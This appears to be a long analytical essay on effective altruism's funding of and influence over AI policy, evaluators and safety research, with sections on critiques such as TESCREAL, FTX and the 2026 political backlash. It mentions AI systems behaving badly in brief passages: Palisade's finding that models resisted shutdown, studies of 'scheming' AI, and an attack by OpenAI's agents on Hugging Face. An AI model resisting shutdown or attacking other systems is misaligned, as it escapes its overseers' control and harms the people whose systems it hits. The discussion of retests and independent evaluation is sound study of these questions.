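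There is little evidence of what the fellows changed. In its own profiles, Horizon describes one who supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. The Senate added the bill to its annual defence legislation, but Congress left it out of the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it.

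Outside money has supported congressional staff since at least 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science began placing scientists in Congress. In 2023 it placed a group of AI fellows with money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. These fellowships work much like Horizon's. Technology companies have the more obvious conflict of interest, since new rules may cost them money. Moskovitz had a conflict too, through an investment in Anthropic that had reportedly grown to about $500m by 2025. He then transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, so he no longer profits personally, but the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

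Horizon's case is also unusual because the same donor, Open Philanthropy, funded the fellows, CSET, and RAND's work on AI. Horizon's co-founder and its senior programme director had worked at CSET, and Matheny, who had moved on to lead RAND, sat on Horizon's advisory board. A senator who checked her fellow's advice with CSET and RAND could wrongly think she had consulted three independent experts.

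Horizon names its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published its grants, so Lazzaro goes too far in calling the influence covert. But someone who received a memo from a Senate fellow might not know who paid its author. Donors to a fellowship, unlike lobbyists, don't have to register and report what they spend. However, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69m on lobbying the federal government in 2022, almost six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon the following year.

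### RAND and President Biden's order

Matheny became head of RAND in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5m in April 2023, $10.5m in October and at least $16m more over the next two years. It let Matheny himself decide how to spend the money. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he spent the October gift on training in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China and research on emerging technology.

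These sums are small relative to RAND's revenue, which *How We're Funded* puts at $469.7m for the 2025 financial year, about 71% of it from the federal government. RAND also lists Jaan Tallinn and a fund advised by Coefficient Giving among its donors there, and says its research is free of ideological bias whoever pays for it. A modest share of a think tank's income can still pay for most of its work on one subject, and the published accounts do not show how much of RAND's AI research depended on these gifts.

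Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results. No model known at the time had reached the threshold for reporting. In December 2023 Politico reported on RAND's part in the order. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cites Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, especially for the fourth section. A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had told a meeting at RAND that RAND's analyses had informed it.

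According to Cruz, RAND's spokesman said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes him as saying that RAND's job is to do research and share it with policymakers. These statements don't contradict Politico's report, since initial recommendations can include a lot of draft text.

Cruz adds that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress the month before. That suggests influence, but others were proposing similar measures, and the leading AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks. In his letter, Cruz also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, and says Matheny was still an Anthropic trustee, though he had left nine months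 earlier.

Cruz could have made a stronger point with the right dates. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic in October 2023, so the head of a think tank that helped draft rules for AI companies also had a formal role in overseeing one of them. Anthropic had publicly announced his position that September. It is unknown whether White House officials took it into account.

Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

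### A bill in California

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill in California by proposing it, helping to write it and campaigning for it. The center is best known for a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

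SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100m to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500m of damage in certain kinds of disaster, such as an attack on critical infrastructure.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for it to be weakened and, after amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He argued that rules based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious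 incidents.

### Influence, expertise and capture

A person has influence over a policy if officials would have decided differently without her. She offers expertise if she knows something that helps officials achieve their own aims and that other specialists can check. Regulatory capture occurs when an interested group shapes rules to serve itself and not the public. To prove it, a critic has to show that the group stood to gain, that it changed the rules, and that the change served the group at the public's expense.

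RAND probably influenced Biden's order, since its staff drafted some of the text, and it offered expertise that the White House wanted. The evidence for regulatory capture is much weaker. Moskovitz had money in Anthropic, and Cruz argues that the order would protect powerful AI companies from competition. But the reporting rules applied only to extremely large models, so they would have burdened companies like Anthropic and OpenAI first. Cruz would need to show that the rules kept competitors out, but his letter gives no example.

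SB 1047 fails the test more clearly. Its sponsors and their donors had influence, because without them Wiener would probably have written a different bill or none. But most of the large companies it would have regulated fought it, which is the reverse of what usually happens when an industry captures its regulator. Critics found one financial interest, held by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. He had co-founded a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers from the law. In July 2024 he announced that he would give up his stake. Newsom vetoed the bill, as its corporate opponents had asked.

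In a looser sense, capture does not have to involve profit. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators adopt an industry's outlook because they respect its members and meet them constantly. Officials could adopt effective altruists' priorities in the same way. The overlap between CSET, Horizon and RAND made this more likely under Biden, but his executive order on AI also had long sections on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so officials were evidently listening to other people too.

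### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak's government announced £100m for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Hogarth had just published an essay in the Financial Times warning about a race to build "God-like AI". He had also invested in Anthropic, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build AI models of this kind. Paul Christiano joined the advisory board, and the taskforce worked with the Center for AI Safety and with an evaluation team from Christiano's research centre. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

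Some of the institute's senior staff came from organisations close to effective altruism. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads the Coefficient-funded group Resolution, was the institute's chief scientist. In 2023, a government that wanted people who could test advanced AI had few other places to recruit them, because the movement had been funding the field for years. The institute can't stop a company from releasing a model, and it needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release.

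The Biden administration set up an American equivalent in November 2023 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in measurement. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over plans to hire Christiano. The sources said staff feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one alleged that managers had rushed him through the hiring process.

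Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to test whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Kaushik also understood why scientists who were used to measurement were uneasy about testing for hypothetical dangers. The government appointed Christiano head of AI safety that April. Ars Technica then looked for public statements by NIST staff who planned to leave and found none. Two anonymous sources are enough to show that some people objected, but not that NIST faced a revolt.

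In December 2023, lawmakers from both parties on the House Science Committee had already raised a more solid complaint about procedure. They criticised NIST for not announcing a competition for research grants connected with the new institute. They were especially worried about a planned partnership with RAND, according to VentureBeat. An open competition would have let officials compare RAND with rivals with other donors.

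The institute's future became less certain after Trump returned to office. Fortune (2025) reported in February that planned layoffs could destroy it, because most of its staff were still on probation. Axios (2025) wrote that Vice President JD Vance's remarks about moving away from AI safety led observers to expect its focus to change even if all its staff stayed. That June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

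CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House forced out Collin Burns after less than a week when it realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an official from Trump's first term, replaced him and left after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a tiny office that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House.

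Christiano still advises the centre, but his OpenAI seat keeps him out of model evaluations, the centre's main work. Anthropic's contacts in government have not helped it much either. In June 2026 the administration blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The White House also left CAISI out of a new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, according to the same article. By then, effective altruists had clearly lost any control they had over American AI policy under Biden.

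### Who pays the outside evaluators

When a government centre is weak, officials rely more on private groups to tell them how dangerous a model is. Many of these groups started with the movement's people or money. METR began as the evaluation team at Christiano's research centre and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In 2024 it received $17m through the Audacious Project, which gathers donations from many philanthropists. Apollo Research had early funding from Open Philanthropy. Goodfire is a for-profit company partly owned by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which invested in it in 2025. Both Apollo and Goodfire now have staff working inside OpenAI as assessors.

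An evaluator funded by donors who fear extinction might look harder for signs of a dangerous AI system than for a biased one. One that depends on AI companies for income has reason not to offend them. Public funding would avoid both problems, but CAISI's staff now answer to a White House that is in a dispute with Anthropic. Evaluators can at least publish their methods and let others repeat the tests, as Google DeepMind's researchers did to check Palisade's claim that models resisted shutdown.

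## Charges of insularity, ideology and misconduct

Critics accuse AI safety researchers of listening mainly to one another and trace their ideas back to eugenics. They also point to fraud, sexual misconduct and killings by people connected with effective altruism or the rationalist community. These charges need different evidence and have different consequences. For example, someone who committed fraud may still be right that AI could kill everyone, but should not sit on an AI company's board.

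### Shared methods and shared money

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

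They conclude that recruitment and research reinforce each other. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She takes a job building language models and reads papers from the forums in her spare time, so the same community shapes both her career and her view of the evidence. Many people have followed parts of this route. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a 2023 survey in which 329 people named their main influences. A quarter listed a university group, 20% listed 80,000 Hours and 11% listed Yudkowsky's writing.

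Shared funders can spread the community's priorities to people who never joined it. In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed says some computer science professors used FTX Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching without asking what the donors wanted. She also says she and her colleagues saw forum users advise each other to play down a project's links to effective altruism. She would prefer the kind of disclosure people expect when a tobacco company funds research.

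An epistemic community can be healthy, and climate scientists form one too. A monoculture is a field whose members rely so heavily on the same assumptions, methods and funders that one mistake can mislead nearly all of them. We can tell the two apart by checking whether members disagree about central questions, whether dissenters can get money and an audience, and whether outsiders test the results.

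Members disagree about the risk and how to respond to it. Soares put the risk at 77% or more when Carlsmith put it at 5%, and MIRI wants to stop the work that Anthropic was founded to do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews with experts in the field, found more division than outsiders might expect. The interviewer had asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others. Dissenters can also get money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on AI risk and gave both first prizes, worth $50,000 each, to sceptical essays. One argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and the other criticised the comparison between training and evolution. However, Open Philanthropy chose the questions and the judges.

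AI safety research often lacks outside review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers post their work online and skip peer review, partly because it takes about three months even at a fast conference. Researchers who want to join the AI Alignment Forum must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. This criticism comes from inside the network, since Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

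Transformer also quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI with the ape language experiments of the 1970s, in which scientists saw more language in their animals than was there. Researchers who expect AI systems to go rogue may likewise read too much into odd behaviour, which is a reason to repeat the experiments with sceptics involved. Google DeepMind's retest of Palisade's shutdown experiment shows that repeating an experiment can change the conclusion, though the people who ran the retest also work on AI safety.

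### Rules for checking safety claims

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reads Ahmed and her colleagues' study as a warning about monoculture and proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, and keep a list of what they don't know. Before anyone relied on a major safety claim, an independent team would have to try to disprove it. Exploratory work would face lighter rules. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but only if a committee that included outsiders approved this and signed a public record. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on adversarial checks.

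In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent test of its main claim. Nine of the ten openly discussed their limitations. One person coded the sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a test runs from zero to about 28%. A separate audit of eight influential papers is harder to interpret. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the published scores for three of the four groups are between 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means strong internal checks without outside replication.

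The code would help outsiders challenge a result, but someone would still have to pay them. If Coefficient Giving funded both the original researchers and their challengers, the challengers might hesitate to embarrass its other grantees. The code also does little to change who enters the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that fellowships train junior researchers well but reproduce the field's narrow range of methods, and that past grants have mostly gone to technical work.

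AI safety therefore looks like an epistemic community with some features of a monoculture, especially in its methods and funding. Agreement among fifty researchers who learned from the same books and mentors is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty who reached the same view separately. This similarity does not refute any premise of the extinction argument, which people outside the community, such as Hinton, also accept.

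Insularity matters more for governance, because a director may find it hard to vote against friends or people who might fund her next job. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, now an OpenAI Foundation director, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. A board should know about and disclose such ties, though the marriage is not evidence of wrongdoing.

### The TESCREAL thesis

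Gebru and Torres (2024) make a much more hostile argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. Émile Torres is a philosopher who belonged to the movement they criticise for ten years. Their acronym stands for seven ideologies:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, a strongly libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1990s
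- singularitarianism, the belief that superintelligence will transform the world and that people should help this go well
- modern cosmism, which looks forward to merging with machines and settling space
- rationalism, meaning the outlook of the rationalist community
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Their case has four main premises:

1. These ideologies belong together because they share founders, members and hopes for the future.
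2. They descend from the eugenics movement in twentieth-century Britain and America, and keep many of its attitudes.
3. They inspired the founders of the leading AI companies to pursue AGI.
4. People who fear AGI and people who want to hurry it both hope to replace present-day humans with enhanced or digital beings.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the pursuit of AGI harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, and that companies use talk of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because it is possible to develop safety procedures for those.

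The first premise fits Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others from the Extropians list, but it is a poor fit for GiveWell's founders, who set out to find evidence about charities. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, objects that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Torres tells Hendrix that many employees of AI companies reject these ideas or don't know about them, so the label is limited evidence of what any individual believes.

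Transhumanism has a historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins do not show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to find racial bias in software. A critic must find a false premise or a bad inference in an argument about AI to rebut it.

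Origins matter more if the old attitudes survive. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that less intelligent people might have more children, among possible threats to humanity's future, though he thought them unlikely to matter soon. The paper is evidence about Bostrom and a way of thinking that persisted in his circle, but it is little evidence about an effective altruist who gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities.

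There is good evidence for the third premise in the founding of DeepMind and Anthropic. But Torres goes further and says that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". That is hard to believe, because the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The philosopher Seth Lazar also objects that the thesis ignores other strands in the history of AI.

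The fourth premise is the weakest. Torres tells Hendrix that "even the most extreme doomers are pro-AGI" and want it as soon as possible. Yudkowsky once wanted that, and he still hopes for a future that most people would find strange. But he now campaigns for a halt with no end date, which he would not do if he still wanted AGI as soon as possible.

Torres is right that readers can misunderstand "existential risk". The term covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so a person who wants to prevent existential risk may not share the public's idea of survival. The argument about extinction does not depend on this broader meaning, since anyone who wants people alive today to live has a reason to care about extinction.

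Torres cites a passage in which MacAskill considers whether the loss of wild animals might be good on balance, since many of them suffer. Brennan replies that Torres takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context. Philosophers should be free to explore unpopular ideas, but the charge has more force against people who hold power over AI. Citizens can reasonably ask what sort of future a director wants before she helps decide how a company uses superintelligence.

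### How recent work uses the thesis

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses the TESCREAL thesis to explain why safety researchers rarely study harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook papers on AI ethics. 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

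Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro placed each paper in one category and defined ethics as the study of harms such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial discrimination therefore counted as ethics, however dangerous its authors thought the problem was. Their comparison of vocabulary partly avoids this difficulty. Of 254 papers focused on race, in any category, only three described racial harm in terms of safety.

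The two fields also tend to have different authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who writes papers with whom, though it leaves out people with only one paper, who make up 78% of the authors. Silva and Oduro say that the neglect of racism "is not an accident" and attribute it to the safety field's intellectual roots. Their counts show the neglect but not that eugenics caused it, and a division between fields can also arise from training, money and separate conferences. The practical criticism doesn't depend on that history, since most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination.

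### FTX and the warnings about its founder

Sam Bankman-Fried took up earning to give after MacAskill suggested it to him as a student. His exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with about $8bn of customers' money missing. His trading firm, Alameda Research, had used much of it. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024. He appealed. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and also came from effective altruism, pleaded guilty, testified against him and received a two-year sentence.

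Time reported in March 2023 that MacAskill, Karnofsky and Beckstead had all heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried by 2019. A group of Alameda's managers had confronted him in 2018 and then left. Some of them described him as dishonest and careless with money, and said he had inappropriate relationships with staff. FTX did not open until 2019, so these complaints could not have revealed the theft of its customers' deposits. But they concerned honesty and bookkeeping, and the movement's leaders still let him become its best-known donor. Beckstead went on to run the FTX Future Fund.

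Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. In December 2023 it announced that the lawyers had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew about the fraud at FTX, but it did not publish their full report. It also agreed to pay FTX's estate about $26.8m, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022.

Bankman-Fried's ethics may have contributed to his crimes. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted with his utilitarianism, the view that one should always maximise total well-being. In a 2022 interview, he said he would take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and would keep playing. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840. MacAskill condemned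 the fraud and pointed to his own earlier writing against doing harm for the greater good. Most effective altruists reject theft, but the movement's habit of maximising expected value made it easy for Bankman-Fried to excuse his conduct.

These charges bear on whether people from the movement are fit to sit on company boards, not on whether AI could kill everyone. Directors have to act on warnings about powerful people, including those who pay for their work, and the movement's leaders failed to act on warnings about Bankman-Fried.

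### Sexual misconduct and an old email

In February 2023 Time published accounts by seven women in effective altruism of harassment, coercion and sexual assault. Bloomberg published similar accounts by women in rationalist circles the following month. Some of the women described a community in which the same people could be housemates, sexual partners and professional contacts, which made it risky to complain or refuse an advance.

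A trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain identified himself as one of the unnamed men in Time's article and resigned that month. CEA's community health team, which handles such complaints, had known about his behaviour since 2021 but had not told the rest of the board. A member of the team apologised, and the charity commissioned an outside investigation. No criminal conviction appears to have resulted from either article. Neither article could establish whether misconduct is more common in these movements than elsewhere, but CEA failed in this case either way. Its staff had to judge a man who helped oversee their own organisation, so the charity needed someone independent to do it.

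In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropians list in the mid-1990s, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He called the email disgusting but did not clearly reject the idea that races differ genetically in intelligence, so many readers thought the apology inadequate. Oxford investigated, and according to Bostrom, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

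These cases have no bearing on the extinction argument. The email gives Gebru and Torres some evidence about one of the argument's founders, though he doesn't sit on either company's board. The failure to pass on a complaint about a trustee is directly relevant to how well the movement's institutions supervise their leaders.

### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, a blogger, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s to work on AI risk, then turned against MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. LaSota's followers, whom outsiders call Zizians, combined fear of AI with militant veganism and a theory that the two halves of a brain can hold different personalities. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest that blocked the entrance to a rationalist retreat.

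Investigators have linked six deaths to the group. In November 2022, tenants in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked their landlord, who survived and shot one of them dead. The parents of one associate were killed in Pennsylvania that December. In January 2025, an attacker stabbed the Vallejo landlord to death, and three days later a border patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont. Prosecutors charged one person with the landlord's murder and another with the agent's. Police arrested LaSota in Maryland in February 2025 on trespassing and weapons charges. By the end of that year, no court had convicted anyone in the group of a killing.

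Rationalists had warned each other about LaSota for years. Organisers excluded LaSota's group from events, and by early 2023 posts on LessWrong and a separate website described it as dangerous. Blaming the whole community for people it had expelled and publicly criticised would be unfair, but LaSota's followers met through that community and took some of its ideas to extremes, so it is reasonable to ask why it attracted them.

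### Are the movements cults?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed three signs of a cult: a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion, and exploitation of members by the leader and an inner circle.

| Sign | Effective altruism | Rationalist community | LaSota's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worship of a leader | No single leader, and members criticise prominent figures in public | Many admire Yudkowsky and some defer to him, but he does not run their lives | Largely fits, by former associates' accounts |
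| Coercive persuasion | Social pressure, strongest where jobs, homes and friendships overlap | The same, with more intense methods in a few small groups | Reportedly fits, including experiments with disrupted sleep |
| Exploitation by leaders | Individual abuses of power, but pledges are voluntary and go to charities | Individual abuses of power | Disputed |

The label does not fit either movement as a whole. A person can read LessWrong or give to GiveWell for years without meeting another member, and people leave without punishment. Giving a tenth of one's income resembles a religious tithe, but the money can go to any charity the donor considers effective.

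The charge fits a few small groups much better. Leverage Research, which organised early Effective Altruism Summits, had staff examine one another's minds in long psychological sessions, and in 2021 a former member described severe distress. Brennan, who is also a rationalist, asked in a 2025 article why the community had produced several such groups. Brennan's answer was partly that the community attracts people who want to save the world and will follow strange arguments, and that some of them end up living and working in small groups that never hear an outside opinion.

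The label "cult" would not refute the extinction argument even if it were accurate, because a cult can be right about a danger. When a company chooses a board member, the label matters less than whether the candidate could lose her home, friends or income by voting against the people around her.

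## The charge that the alarm is a coordinated campaign

Trump administration officials and their allies say that effective altruists organised the alarm about AI extinction. Their charge combines four claims:

1. The people raising the alarm share funders.
2. They coordinate with one another.
3. They act in bad faith, for money or power.
4. Their conclusion is therefore false, and AI does not threaten human survival.

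Many of the groups share funders, and there is good evidence that people in the network helped with some of the publicity in September 2026. The evidence of bad faith is much weaker. Even if critics proved bad faith, they would still have to answer the argument about AI extinction risk.

### How the attacks developed

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that served the company instead of the public. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), he claimed that distrust of AI came from a $1bn plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires with backers such as Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's grants had stopped three years earlier, when FTX collapsed.

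Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked effective altruism by name on 27 February 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) explains that the company wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use its models for autonomous killer robots or mass surveillance of Americans. Nolan and Forlini quote Hegseth's complaint that the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" served to "strong arm" the military. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain threat, and the company sued. The dispute concerned weapons and surveillance, so it offers little evidence about whether the fear of extinction is a coordinated campaign.

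Warnings came much faster after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years training new models there and at OpenAI. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, quotes his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His thread on X drew more than 170 million views.

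Four days later Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked the government and the leading American companies to work together to limit the speed of AI development, and called for international cooperation. He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the essay within hours.

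The administration responded on Monday 14 September. Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. By Thursday, Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an official effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

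The blogger Kevin Bass posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances on 14 September, and another blogger, DataRepublican, announced a map of the whole effective altruist network. The following week a memo about the movement circulated inside the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser who does not work there wrote it. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which makes it sound like official policy. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network.

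Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation, but Congress does not appear to have opened one into effective altruism by late November. After the midterm elections, Democrats were keener to investigate the technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey's joke that executives would have to plant forests to replace the paper for all the subpoenas.

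### An enlightened minority

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, makes an argument that does not require a conspiracy. Palantir sells AI software to the military, so he has an interest in the outcome of the debate. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into the future and the right to make others obey. In a post that Yáñez-Richards quotes for the news agency EFE, he adds that Lenin's followers claimed to know the inevitable course of history, while the new vanguard claims to know its probable course. In his view, both conclude that a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good.

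Sankar has identified a real danger. Outsiders can't easily check an estimate of extinction risk, so someone who claims to know the risk could use that claim to justify almost any restriction. But unlike Lenin, who seized power, most of the people Sankar criticises are asking elected legislators to pass laws.

DataRepublican argues that effective altruists do not need to explain how AI would kill anyone, because in their reasoning any chance above zero, multiplied by the loss of humanity, outweighs every other concern. This is the problem of fanaticism, which Greaves and MacAskill recognise as a possible flaw in their own case. The criticism does not fit Carlsmith or Christiano well, since they give reasons for probabilities of several percent or more. DataRepublican's doubt that anyone can calculate the value of the far future is a stronger objection, but people can fear extinction without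 making that calculation.

The memo claims that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The first phrase is wrong, since impartiality is not a preference for foreigners, but the remark about shrimp has some basis. DataRepublican points to estimates by Rethink Priorities that give 32 shrimp the same "moral weight" as one person, but concedes that the researchers do not present these as ratios of absolute worth. Most voters would still find such comparisons bizarre, but they have no bearing on whether people can control a superintelligence.

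### Shared funders

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the fullest case for a coordinated campaign. It reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support to the employees' open letter. Encode's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, both closely tied to Jaan Tallinn. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Redwood has received money from the same two funders and from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood at $36m.

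The Review is less convincing when it tries to establish who is an effective altruist. It relies on past jobs, past romantic relationships and accounts on the movement's forum, which critics can also open. It also cites the time that Guidelight's Steven Adler spent at the Roots of Progress Institute. The institute promotes technological progress, so his time there is weak evidence that he is part of a campaign to slow technology down.

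Bass argues that Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic enrich his foundation, Good Ventures, and that the foundation funds METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who write about AI. As Anthropic grows, he says, its allies can fund more alarm and then present themselves as the solution. Crozier (2026) similarly reports in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI.

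Bass values the shares at more than $7.7bn, but that seems to be the upper limit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify his claims, notes that Forbes estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May valuation of $965bn, 0.8% is $7.7bn, and the foundation may own less. Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares. METR refuses payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

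Those replies do not remove the conflict of interest. An evaluator whose donors own a large stake in Anthropic has a reason to go easy on Anthropic and to be harder on OpenAI, which METR and Redwood investigated in August. It has less reason to want the whole industry to slow down, because that would probably make the shares less valuable. Bass answers that fear makes the models seem more powerful and leads to rules that help Anthropic. He would need to show that investors pay more for a company after hearing that its products might kill people.

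### Planned publicity

Coxon almost certainly had help with his announcement. The Review found that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes. One belonged to Encode's general counsel and another to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Twenty-seven members of Congress soon reposted it too.

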